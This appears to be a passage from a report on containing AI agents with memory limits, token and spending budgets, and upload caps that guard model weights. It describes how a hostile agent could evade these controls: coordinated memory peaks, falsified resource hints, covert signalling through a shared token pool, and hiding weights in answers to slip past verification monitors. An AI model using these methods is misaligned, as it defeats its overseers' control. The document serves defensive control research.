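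A hard limit helps contain an agent only if the operator is willing to enforce it. If every violation destroys an hour of work, the operator will be tempted to raise the limit or turn it off. Keeping the conversation outside the container means that enforcing the limit destroys less work. However, the saved conversation could carry a hostile agent's plan into the next container, so an investigator should read it before anyone restarts the agent.

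### One hundred agents on one server

Suppose a company runs 100 coding agents on a large server, each with a hard memory limit of 4 GB. Reserving that much for every agent takes 400 GB. An agent that is not at its peak uses about 250 MB, so most of the reserved memory would go unused.

Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time. If each agent is at its peak 2% of the time, independently of the others, the number of agents at their peaks follows a binomial distribution. The chance that more than eight are there at once is

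1 − Σ (k = 0 to 8) C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00019,

or about 2 in 10,000. With eight agents at 4 GB and 92 at 250 MB, the server needs

8 × 4 GB + 92 × 0.25 GB = 55 GB.

The company could therefore buy about a seventh of the memory. However, 2 in 10,000 is a share of the time, and it adds up to 16 seconds a day. As bursts last only one or two seconds, the server might run short around ten times daily. A little more memory makes a large difference:

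| Memory for agents | Peaks that fit at once | Time with more peaks than that |
|---|---|---|
| 55 GB | 8 | 16 seconds per day |
| 70 GB | 12 | 1 second per 100 days |
| 400 GB | 100 | Never |

Large platforms already overcommit in this way. A DeepSeek server accepts a new sandbox if it has spare capacity at that moment. *VenusRL* (2026) reports that accepting sandboxes according to their declared memory left nearly 90% of physical memory unused. Its alternative is to accept a new sandbox only while actual memory use is below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the server can run out of memory later, when the sandboxes already on it start to use more.

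### When agents peak together

The calculation depends on the agents peaking independently. *TideSand* (2026) likewise describes overcommitment as possible when agents run their tools at different times.

Many ordinary events make peaks in demand coincide. Agents working on the same code may all run its tests after an update, and a scheduled job may start dozens of agents at once. Simultaneous starts are normal in training, where a single job on DeepSeek's platform can request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

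Even a rare shared event can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that for 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes, a shared event gives every agent a 50% chance of being at its peak. During the rest of the day the chance is 1.5%, so the average is still 2%. More than eight agents then peak together at least 1% of the time, over 50 times as often as before. During those 14 minutes, about half the agents are at their peaks, and the server needs around 212 GB.

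An operator looking only at each agent's average could not tell the two cases apart. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by submitting many copies of the same task at once. Without any control, many tasks failed because the server ran out of memory.

Hostile agents can deliberately reach their memory limits at the same time. On the server with 55 GB, nine agents at their limits and 91 quiet ones need almost 59 GB, so the server runs out of memory even though no agent exceeds its limit, as in the payday example. The nine don't have to communicate at the time. It's enough that they agreed beforehand to start a large program at noon, or that they all read the same malicious instruction in a shared document.

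The company can contain the damage by putting all 100 agents under one parent group with a hard limit of 55 GB. When the agents together reach that limit, the kernel kills processes only inside the group, and payroll keeps its memory. Flexible memory inside a fixed GPU slice works the same way. The agents can still crash each other, so agents that must not affect each other need separate parent groups, each with enough memory for its own worst case.

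### A limit for each tool call

AgentCgroup is also the name of the control system that Zheng and colleagues built in response to their measurements. It handles a tool call roughly as follows:

1. The agent can declare how much memory it expects to need by attaching a hint such as "memory:high" for a test run or "memory:low" for reading a file.
2. A small program intercepts the Bash command and creates a new control group for it below the agent's own group. The hint determines the new group's soft limit.
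3. If memory runs short, code inside the kernel delays the programs with low priority and, if that isn't enough, freezes them. The code uses eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into a running kernel, so it can react within microseconds.
4. If the command still fails for lack of memory, the agent gets a message in plain English with the peak usage and a suggestion to try something smaller.
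5. When the command ends, the system records its memory use and removes the group.

Because each command runs in a separate group, the kernel can stop a test program without also stopping the agent that started it. An agent might avoid the interception by starting programs some other way, but those programs would still belong to the agent's own group and be subject to that group's overall limit.

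Zheng and colleagues tested the kernel part by replaying three of their memory recordings at 50 times the original speed. One had high priority and peaked at 421 MB. The other two had low priority, peaked at 406 MB each and had soft limits of 400 MB. The three peaks added up to 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without the new controls, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With the controls, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5% of the high-priority process's memory requests took at least 50 milliseconds, down from 71.

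This was a very small test. A recording can't respond to a delay or a message, so the test provided no evidence about the hints. It also depended on Linux kernel changes that were still under review.

Zhang and colleagues later tested AgentCgroup with real programs by replaying recorded tool calls in working sandboxes on a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. It prevented crashes, but a batch of scientific data tasks took 293 minutes. Without controls, the batch took 43 minutes, including the time to repeat crashed tasks. The slowdown came from a soft limit of 400 MB on tasks classed as light. When a program needed more, the kernel spent most of its effort trying to free memory that the program needed again immediately. The original test was unlikely to reveal this because its low-priority recordings exceeded the limit by only 6 MB.

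The comparison is not entirely fair to AgentCgroup. Zhang and colleagues tested it against their own system, and the version they describe classified whole tasks as light or heavy in advance, whereas the original design sets a limit for each tool call. Their result is better evidence against badly chosen soft limits than against separate limits for tool calls. Still, it shows that a soft limit can stop useful work almost as effectively as a hard one, without producing an obvious error message.

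TenonAgent finished the same batch in 7.9 minutes. It starts an action only if the predicted memory fits, shuts down idle sandboxes when memory is short, and pauses sandboxes whose memory use is growing. Some tasks still ran out of memory when the researchers made its safety reserves too small. TenonAgent would also be much harder to audit than a fixed limit, because its controller can revise its decisions every 100 milliseconds.

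### Can a contained agent be trusted to give hints?

AgentCgroup's hints depend on the agent's cooperation. A hostile agent could declare "memory:high" for every call, and if the operator always granted the request, there would be no effective limit. An honest agent could do the same by mistake, or because it followed instructions on a web page.

The operator can make lying less useful by capping the agent's total resource use in advance. If the agent's group has a hard limit of 4 GB, a false hint can loosen the limit on one command but can't get the agent more than 4 GB in total. DeepSeek similarly lets its agents create subprojects and pass on part of their own quota, but a subproject can never exceed its parent's limits.

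On an overcommitted server, an agent that exaggerates its needs can take memory its neighbours are counting on, even under a fixed total. The feedback may also reveal that other agents are busy, although the agent could learn this anyway by timing its own commands.

Predicting the demand from outside is safer than asking the agent, but the agent can still influence the prediction. TenonAgent's predictor reads the command and the task's recent history, much of which the agent wrote. A hostile agent could hide a huge calculation in a script with a harmless name. The hard limit has to hold even when the estimate is wrong, whatever the source of the estimate.

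Hints may be more useful to an auditor than to the scheduler, because the auditor can compare what the agent declared for each command with what the kernel measured. A file search declared as "low" that used 3 GB deserves a closer look even though it broke no limit. Honest agents will make bad estimates too, so a mismatch doesn't prove deception.

### Resource limits in sandbox guidance

Published instructions for running agents often include resource limits. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* recommends a container with limits on processor use, memory and storage. An example from the software vendor Autohand allows 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes, and cuts off the network. The *Docker hardening guide* that the security company Palo Alto Networks wrote for its own agent product limits processors, memory, processes and open files. A process limit stops a program from copying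 itself until the machine can't start anything else.

It is hard to pick one memory limit that suits every workload. Autohand's 2 GB limit is over ten times what Claude Code needed between tool calls, but only half of what the medical imaging task needed at its peak.

The mandatory controls in Nvidia's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* restrict network connections, block the agent from writing files outside its workspace, and protect configuration files from any change. The guidance also recommends, among other measures, giving the sandbox a separate kernel and keeping passwords and keys away from the agent. Neither list includes limits on memory or processor time. This makes sense because the guidance mainly addresses attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, and stealing a password takes hardly any memory.

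Tight limits also affect how capable an agent appears. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points between scores under the most and least generous resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. A safety team that tests an agent under a tight limit could therefore underestimate what it will do with more memory.

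For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team first ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose limits that would not affect the scores. An operator could likewise measure an agent's resource use under generous limits, then set its fixed limits a margin above that. If the agent might be hostile, the operator should also compare the measured use with what the task ought to require, since the agent could waste memory during the measurement to get a higher limit.

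## Token, call and money budgets for AI agents

A financial-services company used an AI agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. In less than an hour, and without being attacked, the agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. The case comes from a report on AI risk by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant, which Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarizes. Churchill (2026) explains in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* that the agent found a corrupted value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and it kept trying to fix the problem.

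Control groups would probably not have helped, because an agent waiting for a reply from someone else's servers uses little memory or processor time of its own. Operators need a budget that counts tokens, calls or money instead. The harness, the program that passes an agent's requests to the model and runs its tools, can enforce such a budget. The company that sells access to the model can also enforce one.

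### Limits per minute and limits in total

The accounting agent spent at least $830 per minute. A $1,000 daily budget would have stopped it after little more than a minute, but a $50,000 monthly budget would have let the whole loop run.

Slower loops can cost just as much. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system was spending only about $3 per minute, so a rate limit designed to catch the accounting agent could easily miss it. An operator therefore needs to limit total spending as well as the rate.

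Some settings look like spending limits but don't stop spending. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on a coding agent over one weekend. According to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, the account automatically bought more tokens in $1,000 increments without requiring approval.

A token budget also doesn't cover an agent's other purchases. In May 2026 an agent assigned to scan a hobby network rented five large cloud servers and ran up a bill of $6,531 in a day, as Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*. The tokens it used to order the servers would have cost very little. Stopping such an agent doesn't necessarily stop the spending, because the provider usually keeps charging for a rented server until someone switches it off.

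### A budget for each resource

Ye and Tan propose writing down an agent's limits before it starts, in what they call a contract. The contract has seven parts: the inputs, the required outputs, the tools and skills the agent may use, the resource budgets, the time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for stopping.

Each resource has its own budget. A contract might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of other spending. If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i that the agent has used by time t, and bᵢ is its budget, the harness stops the agent when

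cᵢ(t) ≥ bᵢ for any resource i.

An agent that has spent its $5 has to stop even if it has 80,000 tokens left. It can't trade one resource for another.

Every contract ends in one of four recorded states: the agent met its criteria, broke a limit, ran out of time, or had its task cancelled. An auditor can compare these records with the provider's invoice, which the agent's operator didn't write. The auditor would first have to settle a small contradiction in the rules. Ye and Tan elsewhere define compliance as cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ, so an agent that uses exactly 10 of its 10 rounds both complies with the contract and violates it.

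Most of this goes only slightly beyond current practice. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared can limit rounds and running time, and seven fully support token limits. Their main addition is a rule for agents that hand work to other agents.

### Dividing 100,000 tokens among sub-agents

Suppose the report-writing agent from the earlier examples has a limit of 100,000 tokens and delegates its work to three sub-agents. If each sub-agent inherited the same limit, together they could use 300,000 tokens. If each then created three more with the same limit, the nine new agents could use 900,000.

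Ye and Tan prevent this by requiring that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's. They also recommend keeping back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises. With a 10% reserve, the parent has 90,000 tokens to hand out, and it can divide them according to how hard it expects each job to be:

| Sub-agent | Weight | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4 | 40,000 |
| Analyst | 3 | 30,000 |
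| Writer | 2 | 20,000 |
| Reserve | – | 10,000 |

If the researcher finishes after 25,000 tokens, the unused 15,000 go back to the parent, which then has 25,000 to spare. The parent could then raise the analyst's budget to 45,000 and still have its original reserve.

The same rule applies one level down. The researcher can create two helpers with 15,000 tokens each, or a hundred with 400 each, but it can't raise its total above 40,000 by creating more helpers. Nested control groups limit memory in the same way.

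Token budgets handle variable demand more easily than reserved memory does, because unspent tokens cost nothing. An operator can therefore set a budget well above an agent's average use, but a runaway agent can spend all of it.

However, returning unused tokens to a common pool weakens the isolation between sub-agents. If the analyst can see how many tokens are in the pool, the researcher can send the analyst a message by choosing how many to leave unspent. This is a version of the leak Lampson described, in which a program passes information through the bill for its services.

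### The last call can exceed the budget

The harness generally learns how many tokens a call used only after the call has finished. It can refuse the next call, but it can't take back the last one. If the harness checks the total after each call, the real limit is

tokens used < budget + largest single call.

If an agent can make several calls at once, all of them may start just before the budget runs out. With k simultaneous calls, the upper limit on total use is the budget plus k times the largest call.

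Later calls tend to be larger, because most agents send the whole conversation to the model every time. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens, so that the first call uses 1,000, the second 2,000, and so on. After n turns, the total is

1,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2.

After 13 turns, the agent has used 91,000 tokens of its 100,000-token budget. The harness allows another call, which brings the total to 105,000.

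This happened on a larger scale in one of Ye and Tan's experiments. An agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. If the harness checked after every call, the last call must have used more than 16,000. If the researcher in the example above had exceeded its budget by this much, the reserve would not have covered the excess. The total would have been 106,000 if the analyst and the writer had also used their full budgets.

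Checking before each call can close most of this gap. The harness can count the tokens it is about to send, and most providers let it set a maximum length for the reply. It then allows the call only if

tokens used so far + input + maximum reply ≤ budget.

The maximum has to include any hidden reasoning that the provider charges for. Ye and Tan mention limiting the reply as an approximate way to control cost. Churchill argues for a check before every action that costs money.

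The stricter check leaves part of the budget unused. Suppose the researcher has used 30,000 of its 40,000 tokens, the next input is 9,000 tokens, and the maximum reply is 4,000. The harness must refuse the call, even though a typical 500-token reply would fit. Servers that reserve GPU memory for the longest possible reply waste memory for the same reason.

Checking costs in advance is harder for tools, because the price of an action may depend on what happens next. A harness can look up the hourly price of a cloud server but not how many hours the agent will keep it.

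### What the 90% saving measured

Ye and Tan's main result is that contracts cut token use by 90%. They had two cooperating agents attempt each of 70 programming problems once with a contract and once without. One agent wrote Python code, and the other ran tests and either approved the code or sent it back.

| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Most rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
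| Messages about the remaining budget | No | Yes |
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The published figures do show that the 50,000-token limit never stopped a run, which rules out cutoffs as an explanation. Token use under contract averaged 3,461 over 70 problems, with a variance of 10.1 million (a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens). A single run of even 30,000 tokens would have made the variance larger.

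The saving must have come from the messages and the other limits. Halving the number of calls explains only part of it, because the average tokens per call also fell, from about 3,850 to 770. Shorter conversations probably account for some of that drop, and the messages may have led the agents to write less.

The contract may also have made the agents less successful. Of 70 problems, they solved 37 with it and 42 without it. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time if contracts had no effect on success. But 70 problems are too few to rule out an effect. A company might accept five more failures to use a tenth of the tokens, but it should take that possible loss into account.

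In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, and Ye and Tan report zero violations of the rule for dividing budgets. They checked whether the budgets added up to no more than the total when the parent handed them out, which simple addition should be enough to ensure. The agent that used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000 was part of this experiment, but it doesn't count as a violation because the rule covers how many tokens an agent is allocated, not how many it uses.

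The harness did stop that agent, which is the better evidence for containment. Contracts also seem to prevent some endless loops. In a test with 24 emergency announcements, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished.

### Telling an agent its budget

The messages in the programming experiment are an example of budget-aware prompting, which regularly tells the model how much of its budget it has used and how much remains. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement because a model can ignore the messages. They cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets that appeared only in their instructions.

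Telling an agent about its budget can increase its spending. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents a fixed number of calls to each of two tools, a search tool and a page reader. In some runs, a note after every tool result listed the calls used and remaining. The figures below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

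| Calls allowed per tool | Running account? | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the agent with 10 calls and a running account did as well as the agent with 100 calls and no account, at 31% lower cost. The comparison between the two agents with 10 calls is more relevant to containment. The one with the running account cost 31% more than the one without, because it used more of the same allowance.

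An operator wants a helpful agent to plan its work around its remaining budget. A hostile agent told the same figure could use it to finish what it is doing before the harness stops it. Hiding the figure might make such planning harder, although an agent could often estimate its remaining budget from its own activity. Whether or not the agent is told its budget, the limit has to be enforced from outside the model, and the budget message is an optional way to help the agent work efficiently.

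### Poisoned sources and stolen keys

Attackers can also make an agent waste money. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, calls the general problem "unbounded consumption". It ranked tenth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models and sixth on the 2026 list. Invicti, a software security company, explains that the 2026 entry puts less emphasis on attacks that make a service unavailable and more on attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker.

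The 2026 entry recommends spending caps and limits that account for tokens, because counting requests is not enough. SC Media quotes OWASP's example of a long conversation in which the first turn costs about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50. A limit of 100 requests would allow either 100 one-turn conversations costing about $0.10 in total, or one long conversation whose last turn alone costs five times as much.

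One way to exploit an agent is fan-out, in which each result leads to several more searches. Suppose every page an agent reads lists five related topics and the agent looks up all of them. The number of calls after each level is

1, 6, 31, 156, 781.

Limiting the agent to two levels below the first page would stop it at 31 calls. A budget for total calls would stop it however the pages were linked.

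The security company Forcepoint simulated an attack on a research agent, using a source that kept suggesting new topics. According to SC Media, the agent without a budget made 500 tool calls, which cost $10. With a call budget, a limit on levels and a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when it detects fan-out, the agent made one call, which cost $0.02.

This contrast illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the risk. Forcepoint chose the price per call and the 500-call maximum for the demonstration, and used a simulated lookup tool instead of a live website. An agent that stops after one call has done hardly any research, so an operator would need to know how often the same circuit breaker interrupts a legitimate search on a broad subject. Forcepoint said it had not yet seen this attack in practice.

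Another attack needs only one call. An attacker adds an instruction to question every assumption from every angle, and the model produces far more reasoning than the user's question requires. A harness that checks total usage only after each call would let this one finish, so attackers can deliberately push usage further over the budget.

A budget in the harness doesn't help if someone steals the key, the secret code that identifies a customer to the model provider, because the thief can then call the model directly. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that someone used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker got an agent at METR, an AI research organization,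 to reveal its key, then used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits.

A contained agent could do the same if it could read its own key and reach the provider without going through the harness. The operator should therefore keep the key where the agent can't read it and set a spending limit with the provider, which applies to every use of the key. Forcepoint also recommends a hard cap for each key.

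Alerts are a weaker safeguard. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), an earlier edition of the report that described the accounting agent, advises companies to watch for sudden changes in token use. But one group of thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off such alerts. An alert about a fast loop may also arrive after most of the money is spent.

### How budget size affects what agents can do

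If agents need many tokens to do anything dangerous, a token budget limits what they can do as well as what they cost. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, raising the budget from 10 calls to 100 increased the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points. The uninformed agent usually gave up or settled on an answer after about 14 searches, so it left most of the larger budget unused.

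More recent agents make better use of large budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about 8% of its smaller cybersecurity tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and a few required up to 50 million. On a set of software engineering tasks, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On simulated computer networks, the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

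Across the cybersecurity tests, AISI found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so every doubling of the budget added about the same amount. In symbols,

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where b is the gain from each doubling. This can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

The same relationship makes a cap a crude way to reduce capability. If b is 5 percentage points, halving the budget lowers the success rate by only 5 points, and cutting it to a tenth lowers the rate by about 17 points while also interrupting many legitimate tasks. Making an agent harmless this way would require cutting its budget so far that the agent would be of little use.

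A cap that works today may also be less effective next year. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens on its smaller cybersecurity tasks so that it can compare models fairly. Under that limit, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which already have successors, solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take a human expert up to about 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI considers the cap a real constraint, because without it the success rates would be too high to estimate how long a task the models can handle.

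The Decoder adds that newer models benefit more than older ones from larger budgets. A fixed cap therefore keeps newer models further below their full ability, even though they can do more within it than older models can.

Time limits can themselves lower a model's score. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under different settings. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, and 86% with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. The share of puzzles on which it ran out of time fell from 26% to 10%. If those puzzles were counted as failures, the model solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished under either setting, so the time limit, rather than the amount of reasoning, could account for almost the whole difference.

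An operator who tests an agent with 1 million tokens before setting its budget can miss abilities that appear at 10 million. Those abilities may still appear in deployment when each run is limited to 1 million, because an agent that can save its notes can continue the task in another run, and ten agents with 1 million tokens each can share their work. The test budget should match the total that cooperating agents could use on one goal across all runs, and the operator needs to limit that total as well as each run.

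A token budget does little to stop harmful actions as short as the payroll email, which is about 50 tokens long. The accounting agent had permission to write to the company's billing databases. Its calls averaged about $3.30 each, so even a $100 budget would have allowed about 30. That budget would have prevented nearly all of the $50,000 bill, but any of those 30 calls could still have changed a customer's account. Churchill's remedy for this risk is to let the agent only propose corrections, which a person or a separate check would then apply.

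## Upload limits on servers that hold model weights

An upload limit can stop someone from stealing the weights of a leading AI model, because the weights can take up terabytes. Anyone who copies them, whether a hacker, an employee or the model itself, can run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. A spending cap does little to stop a harmful 50-token email, because such a short message uses so little of the budget.

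Weights are worth stealing because they cost much more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

An upload limit, or egress limit, caps how fast data can leave the servers that store the weights.

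### How long a copy takes

The basic calculation is

time to leak = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate.

With an upload limit of 10 GB per day, copying a 1 TB model off a server takes 100 days. Over an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit per second, it takes about two and a quarter hours. The limit forces a thief to avoid detection for more than three months, and if an alarm goes off on day 30, the thief still lacks 70% of the file when the security team starts investigating.

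The calculation holds however the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB of data from it. The defender therefore doesn't have to predict the attack, but does have to count the bytes leaving by every route.

The cap has to cover all the servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast theft in which 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 10 GB per day, together they could send 100 TB per day, a rate that would copy out the whole model in under 15 minutes. The paper treats very slow thefts as less of a concern, because the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

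A thief may also need only a compressed copy of the weights, so RAND advises setting limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller, which would cut the 100 days to 10.

### RAND's recommended limits

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. Upload limits first appear at level 3, which covers criminal groups and insiders, and apply to researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. RAND suggests letting these researchers send any program to a secure server but limiting the output they get back, for example to 400 kB per hour. At that rate, about 3.5 GB per year, copying out a 1 TB model would take about 285 years.

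Another of RAND's examples is much looser. It gives each researcher a quota of 1 GB per month and allows up to 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could remove the whole 1 TB model in 20 months, or 60% of it per year, although RAND's suggested ceiling for this kind of access is 1%. An auditor therefore has to check the total of the quotas as well as each one.

At level 4, which covers most operations by state-sponsored hackers, the cap applies to every network connection and is enforced by hardware, such as cables that cannot carry data faster than the cap allows. RAND's example is a total of 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, this is 137 MB per day, so a full copy would take 20 years. An auditor can check a cable's capacity without trusting the software behind it.

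Some of the experts thought upload limits were extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. RAND says that the right threshold needs more research, and that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 security measures under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it activated as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights.

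Anthropic presented very tight upload limits as a goal. It expected the permitted rate to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. The announcement doesn't state the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out.

Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the controls experimental. Because of them, Anthropic had already had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection. The AI Safety Level 3 standard does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or hackers from national governments, so it is less ambitious than RAND's level 4.

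Keri Warr of Anthropic has since co-written research on a complementary defence that inspects the outgoing text. The defence addresses a problem bandwidth limits cannot solve for a popular service.

### A billion answers a day

RAND's level 4 limit would allow a 1 TB model to send about 68,000 answers of 2 kB per day. A service that sends a billion such answers emits

1,000,000,000 × 2 kB = 2 TB per day,

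or twice the size of the model. Any total cap that lets this service run also lets the weights leave in half a day.

Variable demand makes the problem worse. If the busiest day needs 4 TB, the cap has to be at least 4 TB. On an average day, half of that allowance is unused, and a thief could send out two copies of the model without delaying any customers. The operator could adjust the cap to follow demand, but a thief who can create fake customers could then raise the cap.

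*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives a more optimistic estimate for a developer's most powerful model. It argues that a company expecting a model to generate far more text than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training. Such a model might therefore generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, or not many times more. This reasoning works less well for the smaller, cheaper models that companies build for heavy use.

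As an example, Redwood Research imagines a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for everyone on Earth, a total of 800 trillion tokens. Whether the books are larger than the model depends on how well they compress:

| Data per token | Total upload | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (roughly uncompressed) | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | Equal |
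| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | One tenth |

### Sending less data out

An operator can start by separating user text from all other traffic. Administrators' connections need little capacity, so they can be capped very low, and a large file sent over them would stand out. Redwood Research suggests giving the company's own researchers a second data centre next to the first, because much of their data never has to leave for the outside world. The model's private reasoning and rejected drafts don't have to leave either.

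The answers themselves still have to leave, but the operator can compress them with the help of a weaker model that it can afford to lose. The proposal works like this:

1. An outer data centre receives a question and forwards it to the inner one, which holds the valuable weights.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre runs the weaker model over the answer and encodes only what the weaker model would have failed to predict.
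4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the text and sends it to the user.

If the weaker model gives a token a probability of p, that token takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 93% takes about 0.1. In a small experiment with old models, Redwood Research got below 1 bit per token but thought reaching 0.1 was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

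The cap then applies to the compressed data. This helps the defender because weights are generally harder to compress than text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out. The paper suggests going further with the most capable models by having them only answer questions from a less capable model, within a strict limit on bits. The less capable model would write the full text for the user.

The Redwood Research proposal, whose author disclaimed any expertise in security, estimates about a 25% chance that upload limits would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

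### Limits per account

Data hidden in answers is useful only if an accomplice receives it. Rinberg and colleagues recommend letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't start sending data on its own. The accomplice then needs accounts to make requests, and the operator can limit each account.

RAND gives the example of a limit of 100 tokens per second for each set of credentials. A token can carry about 2 bytes, so one account could receive at most 17 MB per day and would need about 158 years to collect 1 TB. A thousand accounts would need only 58 days, so the operator has to make accounts hard to obtain in bulk, for instance by checking customers' identities. Large business customers may also need a much higher limit, which would let a thief who takes over one of their accounts collect data faster.

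### Checking that answers are genuine

Rinberg and colleagues mainly propose checking whether the model wrote the answers. A language model's server picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Another server with the same model, question and seed should make almost the same choices. A compromised server that hides data in an answer has to pick different tokens.

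A trusted system records every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server then repeats a random sample of the answers and looks for differences. This is cheaper than writing the answers again, because the server can process a finished text in one pass. The sample can also be small. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, checking 460 of them gives a

1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 99%

chance of including at least one.

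Honest servers also occasionally produce different tokens, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens could vary for this reason, and a thief could hide some data in those tokens. For one model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that their check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. A 1 TB model behind a service that sends 1 TB of text per day would then take more than 200 days to leak instead of one. The service with a billion answers could leak 0.5% of 2 TB, or 10 GB, per day, which brings the leak time back to 100 days without reducing the number of answers.

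The estimate assumes that the thief can't alter the records, predict which answers will be in the sample, or send signals through the timing of messages.

Turning such differences into a reliable alarm is difficult. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatched token. They tested an alarm that went off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. It flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and completely missed one kind of attack. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the result is mainly evidence against raising an alarm as soon as their method classes one token as dangerous.

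Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that accumulates evidence across answers. Its score starts at 1, rises after answers with suspicious mismatches and tends to fall after answers without them, and an alarm goes off if it reaches 200. In theory, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, but this holds only if customers' questions and the server software stay similar to those used for calibration. If users change their habits, the service might have to recalibrate the monitor.

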